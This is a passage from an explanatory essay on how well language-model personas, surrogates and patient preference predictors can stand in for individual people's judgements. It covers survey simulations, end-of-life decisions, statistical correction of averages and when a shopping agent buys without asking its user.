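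2. The persona states these attitudes in words, and the model sees the same text before every question.
3. The program sharpens the model's probabilities so that the person answers consistently. At the setting the researchers chose, a 60–40 leaning becomes about 94–6.
4. The program adjusts the answers to match known totals for Democrats, Republicans and independents. If too few simulated Democrats support a tax, it moves those closest to supporting it until the share is right.

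The last step, calibration, needs published survey results for the same questions. In Kumagae and Kaneko's study, it improved how well simulated respondents covered the real population, but it can't supply the connections between answers to different questions. After Bang and colleagues matched ordinary demographic personas to the overall totals, the personas' opinions on unrelated issues were still more strongly correlated than real people's, by a factor of 1.5 with Qwen and 2.4 with Gemma.

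The researchers tested the full method on three American surveys: 14 policy questions, 12 questions from the General Social Survey, and five on federal spending. They measured the distance between the simulated and real correlations among answers, so a smaller number is better. This table compares the methods at the point where simulated people are 90% as consistent as real ones, so that random answers can't make a method look better.

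| Survey and model | Hidden attitudes | Best other persona | Another sample of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen | 1.65 | 2.15 | 1.10 |
| Policy, Gemma | 1.70 | 2.16 | 1.10 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 1.11 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.95 | 1.39 | 0.72 |
| Spending, Qwen | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Spending, Gemma | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

Hidden attitudes did best in every row, though their lead in the last could easily be due to chance. A longer persona wasn't enough by itself, since replacing the attitudes with hobbies and daily routines made the correlations less realistic. Results for GPT-6.1 Sol were mixed. With party totals, telling it that people hold mixed views worked better than hidden attitudes (1.91 against 2.22), because the model applied each assigned attitude too uniformly across questions on the same issue.

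None of this helps a proxy judge, because the program assigns the attitudes without looking at the person's answers. A simulated Democrat who doubts climate policy may represent a real one who is passionate about it. Assigning attitudes this way is like tossing the coin in the recipe example once and keeping the result. Bang and colleagues say they aim to reproduce a public's patterns of opinion and do not try to match individual respondents.

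### Restoring the person

To recover an individual, the model needs facts that are related to the answer. Garzón and colleagues tested this by giving their model either seven demographic facts or about 175 of the person's other survey answers as well. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, on other people's answers to each question. These are correlations across people:

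| Question | Demographics | With 175 answers | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of living to a given age | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Chance of working full time after 63 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.61 |

The extra answers improved individual predictions on 14 of the 15 questions tested and made no difference on the other. They also brought the overall distribution closer to the real one on 12 of the 15. Spread and accuracy improved together in this case because the new variation came from the people themselves. The random forest still did better than the model on 11 questions, so the model was not using all the available information.

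The researchers removed only the question being predicted, so closely related questions stayed in the persona. This makes it a lenient test of general understanding, but a realistic one of what a company with detailed records could do.

Richer personas were less successful at reproducing a finding about why people save for retirement. In the original study of 270 American workers, the effect of financial knowledge on saving depended on the combination of people's risk tolerance and how much they thought about the future. Only the simulations with survey answers showed a significant effect of this kind, at about half the original strength. But they also reversed the relationship between risk tolerance and thinking about the future, and produced another effect that the original study hadn't found. A researcher using them to look for new findings could not have told which results to believe.

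If related facts matter most, we need a way to choose them. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of picking five facts for each persona, using six models and four surveys from Germany and the United States. The best method, also among the simplest, was to take the five questions whose answers correlate most strongly with the answer to be predicted. It beat letting the language model choose and picking the questions with the most similar wording. This fits Suchecki and Florès's finding that models rely too heavily on whichever clue sounds closest to the question.

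Personas also helped more on questions that divide people than on questions where nearly everyone agrees. Fröhling and colleagues scored only the overall distribution of answers, so they didn't show that the same five facts are best for predicting individuals. That seems likely, though, since a fact unrelated to people's answers doesn't help a model predict how those answers differ.

Their method works only if some people have already answered the question. For a proxy judge, a developer could have a few hundred users rate the same pairs of replies, then find the handful of pairs whose ratings best predict the ratings of the others. A new user would then need to judge only that handful. Asking the new user to explain each choice may also help, since spoken reasons helped PersonaJudge more than verdicts alone.

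## When can a proxy's judgement stand in for the person's?

Even a good proxy will sometimes be wrong about a person, but so will that person's husband or daughter. When a patient can't communicate, doctors still usually ask a surrogate, either a close relative or someone the patient has named, which treatment the patient would have chosen. Surrogates are a fairer comparison for a proxy than the crowd workers in Dong and colleagues' test, who had only a list of facts about a stranger.

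### How well do relatives know what a patient wants?

Researchers test surrogates by questioning patients who can still decide for themselves. The patient says whether they would want a treatment in a hypothetical situation, and the surrogate separately predicts the patient's answer. In one scenario, the patient has been in a coma for months after a stroke, breathes through a machine and is unlikely to wake up. The question is whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops.

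Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than relatives appointed by default, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no difference to accuracy.

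Evidence is mixed on whether discussing a person's wishes in advance helps a proxy judge for them. *I Wish I Knew* cites a study of couples in which planning ahead didn't predict how well people knew their partner's wishes. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found a median agreement of 71% across the studies it reviewed. It also describes two small studies in which surrogates did better after they had discussed the patient's preferences or heard the patient talk about their values.

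Whether 68% is good depends on what a simpler predictor would score. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) applied a single rule to every patient. The rule predicts that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that they don't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates were right 78.4% of the time. Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

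The rule is like a generic judge because it contains no information about the patient. Surrogates had often known the patient for decades, but they did no better than the rule. They may know something about the individual but lose that advantage by making other errors, as Peng and colleagues' digital twins did.

High agreement can also be misleading. A study of stroke treatment with the same main title as the 2006 review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Surrogates correctly predicted the choices of 192 patients. But 195 patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right three more times. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.18. On a question about joining a clinical trial, where half the surrogates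 predicted "yes", kappa was −0.02.

Some errors in predicting a patient's wishes may occur because the patient is unsure. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their wishes about end-of-life care in unexpected ways. Perfect agreement with the patient is therefore unrealistic for both surrogates and digital twins.

### Friends and Facebook Likes

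Computer models have judged people's personalities more accurately than their friends did. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) used data from 86,220 volunteers who had completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. The models predicted the volunteers' traits from the pages they had "liked" on Facebook, and Facebook friends also rated their personalities. The models' predictions correlated with the volunteers' own scores at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings. According to the University of Cambridge, only a spouse could rival the computer once it had enough Likes.

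That lead is modest. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.56 puts a person on the correct side of the average 69% of the time, compared with 66% for a correlation of 0.49.

The comparison also treats people's descriptions of themselves as correct, so a friend who sees someone's faults more clearly than that person does is scored as less accurate. That is less of a problem for a proxy judge, whose task is to match the person's own verdict. But a personality score sums up many answers, and you can't tell which of two replies someone would pick from knowing that they are anxious.

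### A predictor for patients who can't answer

Since relatives are often wrong and find these decisions distressing, some ethicists want to give them a prediction to consult. The philosophers Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would survey many people about hypothetical treatment choices and then predict a patient's wishes from facts such as age and gender. Critics objected that this bases a person's treatment on what similar people want.

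*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own material instead. This could include emails, medical records, answers to questionnaires about treatment, or choices in a game designed to reveal what the patient values. Relatives could add what they know. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how much the patient would want their family involved, and how sure they would be about both.

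One example is a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Most women her age might refuse it, but her own writing might suggest that she would accept it.

Consent is difficult because the patient can no longer give it. Ideally, Earp and colleagues would ask people in advance whether they want a predictor and what it may read. In 2024 they listed four options for cases where nobody had asked, without taking a position: getting permission from relatives, using only public information, going ahead without permission, or not using the predictor. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), a reply by Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues to their critics, recommends requiring explicit consent from the patient or a proxy for each type of data, at least at first.

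A patient might also object to the method even if its prediction is right, because they don't want a hospital to work out their dying wishes from their social media posts. Earp and colleagues reply that such people could decline or exclude those sources. That protects people who state their wishes in advance, but the predictor is meant mainly for patients who left no instructions, and many of them won't have left any about the predictor either.

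### Who has the authority to decide?

Even a correct prediction doesn't settle what doctors should do. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have chosen from the ethical claim that doctors should follow that choice. A predictor can help only with the factual question. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that people may mistake an algorithm's confidence for ethical authority. It adds that medical records often contain little about the preferences of marginalised patients, so a predictor could have the least information about the people whom hospitals already understand least.

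Other critics worry that a distressed family would find it hard to reject a precise-looking answer from the predictor, or would feel that they had to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives and doctors would remain responsible, and that families could choose not to consult the predictor. A disagreement with it might also reveal that a relative is following their own wishes instead of the patient's. But the option not to consult the predictor doesn't protect a family who have already seen its prediction.

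Some philosophers argue that a machine can't respect a patient because it can't appreciate the reasons behind their wishes. Earp and colleagues think this holds the machine to a higher standard than relatives. If a grandfather said he would refuse treatment in a coma, his family can respect that without knowing why. This is a good reply when he said so himself, but it is less convincing when a model has inferred his view from emails about other things.

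Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, uses this difference to argue against the whole proposal. If the patient's records contain statements that bear on the decision, the family can read them directly and see when the patient wrote them and whether the patient was joking. Fine-tuning removes that context. If there are no such statements, the model relies on general patterns from its training but may still write in the patient's style. Marchegiani would instead use AI to search the records and show relevant passages word for word, sorted by whether they support or oppose a treatment.

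Even without direct evidence of what a person would want, many weak clues can add up. Park and colleagues' interviews helped somewhat in predicting people's answers to questions they hadn't answered in the interviews. But a small gain on survey questions is a weak basis for a decision about life support. If a family searches for direct evidence and finds none, they at least know there is none to find, whereas a fluent prediction could hide that.

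The definition of a correct prediction also matters. Earp and colleagues agree with a critic that treatment should fit the patient's deeper values, even where the patient would have chosen differently. For example, someone might refuse an injection only because they are terrified of needles. This aim is reasonable for medicine, but it makes the predictor harder to test. If a prediction differs from what the patient chose, the developers could say that it matched the patient's values better than the patient's own choice did.

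### What the tests have shown so far

The closest thing to a working predictor is a set of three machine-learning models trained on survey data. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of ageing and retirement to predict whether people would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another information likely to be in medical records, and the third added more about personal preferences. The models' average accuracy was up to 70.6%, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners.

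This is good evidence that statistics can be about as accurate as a partner's guess on one common question, but we can infer little from it about fine-tuned language models or rarer decisions. Predictors, like surrogates, have to be more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

Earp and colleagues expect language models to do better. They cite a score of about 85% from the first version of Park and colleagues' interview study, and argue that a predictor this accurate would be far better than most surrogates. But that score is normalised accuracy, unlike the surrogates' 68%. Without normalisation, the latest interview simulations match 69% of survey answers, often to questions with more than two options, so we can't tell from either figure how a simulation would compare with a surrogate.

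*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) reports on a different medical task, in which members of the community weighed aims for allocating donor hearts, such as years of life gained and survival on the waiting list. A simple formula that gave each aim a fixed weight predicted their choices at least as well as language models did, even though the models also had the participants' written explanations.

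Tests on real patients are harder. Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad is developing a predictor with data from Harborview, a hospital in Seattle. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, an Ars Technica article from October 2025, he can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms the choice. Those patients may differ from the ones who die or never recover the ability to answer. *Patient preference predictors revisited* notes that 18 years after the original proposal, no hospital had adopted such a predictor.

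### Correcting an average

A researcher who needs only an average can correct a proxy's errors without improving its judgement of individuals. The method is to ask a random sample of people, measure how far the proxy's predictions for them are off on average, and apply that correction to its predictions for everyone else. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general version in 2023, called prediction-powered inference:

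corrected average = average prediction for everyone else + average of (real answer − prediction) in the sample

Suppose a company wants to know how much its users like a new assistant, on a scale from 0 to 100. It asks four of them and has a proxy predict the ratings of those four and 1,000 others. (Four people would be far too few in practice.)

| | Own rating | Prediction | Own rating − prediction | Prediction after correction |
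|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | 70 | 70 | 0 | 55 |
| Marcus | 30 | 60 | −30 | 45 |
| Ingrid | 60 | 60 | 0 | 45 |
| Sam | 40 | 70 | −30 | 55 |
| Average | 50 | 65 | −15 | 50 |

The proxy's predictions for the other 1,000 users average 68. Its predictions for the people in the sample were 15 points too high, so the corrected average is 68 − 15 = 53.

The correction fixes the average, but the company still doesn't know what any one person thinks. The original predictions were exactly right for Leila and Ingrid and 30 points too high for Marcus and Sam. The corrected predictions are 15 points too low for Leila and Ingrid and 15 points too high for Marcus and Sam, so the average distance from people's own ratings is still 15 points.

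If the predictions are poor, this correction can make the estimate less precise than the sample's own average. Researchers therefore give the predictions a weight, λ:

estimate = sample's average rating + λ × (average prediction for everyone else − average prediction for the sample)

With λ = 1, this gives 50 + (68 − 65) = 53, the same as before. With λ = 0, it ignores the proxy and gives the sample's own average, 50. If there are many more predictions than real answers, the best weight is

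λ = correlation between ratings and predictions × (spread of ratings ÷ spread of predictions)

The sample also has to come from the same population as everyone else. If the company asked only its most enthusiastic users, the correction would be wrong for the rest.

### How many real answers can a proxy replace?

The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation across people between predictions and real answers. Unlimited predictions, with the best λ, can reduce the variance of the estimate by at most a fraction ρ². This table shows the effect that would have on a survey of 1,000 people.

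| Correlation across people | Largest reduction in variance | Equivalent number of real answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1,010 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 1,042 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1,333 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 1,961 |

A proxy therefore has to tell people apart to help much, even when the researcher wants only an average. If its predictions match the average but don't distinguish who would give which answer, their correlation with people's real answers is zero, and the researcher must survey just as many people as before. With the correlation of about 0.2 that Peng and colleagues found for their digital twins, even an unlimited number of twins would add the equivalent of only 42 people to a survey of 1,000.

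*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* tests whether twins can predict who will answer higher or lower than others in the same group, using 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data. Each experiment compared two groups of people who had seen different versions of a question. The median within-group correlation between the twins' predictions and people's actual answers was 0.028, and only two of the 12 experiments had a correlation above 0.1.

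Whether the twins reproduced an experiment's overall result did not indicate how high this correlation would be. In an experiment on framing, where people react differently to the same options described in different ways, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations in people and 0.94 in twins, but the correlation within groups was 0.003. In the experiment with the highest correlation, 0.26, the twins' overall effect went in the wrong direction.

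The researchers then imagined a study that had recruited only 90% of its planned participants and wanted twins to make up the rest. This requires

ρ² > 1 − 0.9, so ρ must be above about 0.32

None of the 12 experiments reached that level. In 500 random trials of each at its original size, the twins never made up the shortfall.

In smaller studies, with 114 of 128 planned participants, the calculation sometimes suggested that the twins could help. For the best experiment, this happened in 17.8% of trials, probably because the correlation looked higher in those samples than it was. In those trials, the twins reduced the variance by only 2.9% on average. Making up for the 14 missing people would have required a reduction of about 11%.

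The researchers also tested the twins on how much American Democrats and Republicans exaggerate the other party's hostility. This question should have suited the twins better because the six models knew each person's party, which was directly relevant. The best average correlation, from GPT-5.4, was still only 0.22. Real answers corrected large errors in the models' averages. With 500 answers, GPT-4.1-mini's error fell from about 47 points to 3.5. But 500 answers are informative by themselves, and adding the models' predictions often made the estimate less precise. At best, under favourable assumptions, the predictions reduced variance by 6.9%.

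In this experiment, the researchers measured the correction in one group of people and applied it to predictions for another. Nobody had asked the second group the same questions, so the researchers couldn't check whether the correction was right for them. A company that measures its proxy's correction on American users and then applies it in India would have the same problem.

### Five questions about a proposed use

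Before relying on a proxy, a developer or researcher can ask:

1. Is the target an average or one person's verdict? A random sample of real answers can correct an average. For an individual, the proxy has to be right about that individual.
2. Can the people concerned give some verdicts of their own for checking? These have to be new verdicts on the same kind of task. A proxy that predicts someone's politics well may still misjudge their taste in shoes.
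3. Which simple predictors does the proxy beat? For an average, it should improve on the real sample alone. For one person, it should beat the most popular choice and the person's own most frequent answer.
4. Can the proxy abstain and hand the case back? The developer needs to know both how accurate it is on the cases it keeps and how many it returns. As the results on confident verdicts showed, a proxy can look accurate by keeping only the easy ones.
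5. What does an error cost, and who pays? A mistake that someone can undo tomorrow calls for less evidence than one they can't.

### Ranking two assistants for a population

Suppose a company has to choose between assistants A and B for its users. It simulates 20,000 of them, and 60% of the simulated users prefer A. It then asks 400 randomly chosen real users, and 51% prefer A. The proxy had predicted that 61% of those same 400 would prefer A.

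If people split about evenly, a proxy that picks the right assistant for 60% of them has a correlation of 0.2 with their choices. The spreads are about the same, so λ should also be about 0.2:

estimate = 51 + 0.2 × (60 − 61) = 50.8%

The lead that looked clear in the simulation has almost disappeared. With 400 real users, the margin of error is about five points either way, so the company can't yet say which assistant more people prefer. The 20,000 simulated verdicts add about as much precision as 16 more real users would.

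Simulation may still be useful earlier on. If the company has 30 versions of an assistant, it could use proxies to discard some that look clearly worse, then test the rest with real users. Kirk and colleagues' pooled rankings in PRISM-X suggest that this could work. The company should include a few discarded versions in that test to see whether the proxies are rejecting good ones.

When the result is this close, the company can abstain and either ask more people or offer both assistants. It should also check whether particular groups disagree with the overall result, which requires enough real users from each group. Without this check, people with unusual tastes could end up with an assistant they dislike because a small majority preferred it.

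### Approving a purchase for one user

Suppose an agent finds a pair of running shoes for Nadia and can either buy them or ask her first. The agent can't use a correction based on other shoppers to determine whether she wants this pair.

The developer can check the proxy against the person's record of approving and rejecting earlier purchase suggestions, but has to measure how many of her refusals it predicts. If she approved 95 out of 100 suggestions, a proxy that always approved would agree with her 95% of the time and catch none of the five purchases she didn't want.

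*Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025) tested how well four language models could predict people's choices of heating system. Most set-ups did better than guessing among the three options. On average, the models did best when they received only the person's earlier choices, and additional text made most of them less accurate. A conventional statistical model of choice was more accurate than most of the language models. Before a developer trusts a shopping agent with Nadia's money, the agent should have to predict her choices more accurately than such a model.

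How accurate it needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost her. If p is the probability that she would approve, buying without asking makes sense only when

(1 − p) × cost of an unwanted purchase < cost of asking

Suppose answering a question takes 50 cents' worth of Nadia's attention, and returning the shoes would cost her $10 in time and postage. The agent should buy without asking only if it is more than 95% sure. For a $300 flight that she can't cancel, it would have to be more than 99.8% sure.

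Nadia's own record is rarely long enough to justify that much confidence. If a proxy makes no errors in n independent checks, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. Showing that it is wrong less than 5% of the time would take about 60 checks without a mistake, and meeting the standard for the flight would take about 1,800. The developer could combine data from many users, but the proxy's error rate for Nadia might be higher than the average if her tastes are unusual.

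The agent can also ask Nadia, which a proxy can't do with a patient in a coma. A prediction that she would approve a purchase isn't the same as her approval. She could approve some purchases in advance, for example by letting the agent reorder the same coffee for up to $20 a month. The agent would then be following her instruction and would need to predict much less.

For everything else, the agent could show her the shoes, the price and any relevant comments she has made before, then let her decide. If it buys the wrong pair without asking, she pays for it and the shop still makes a sale. A developer that offered to cover the cost of unwanted purchases would have a good reason to make its agent ask more often.
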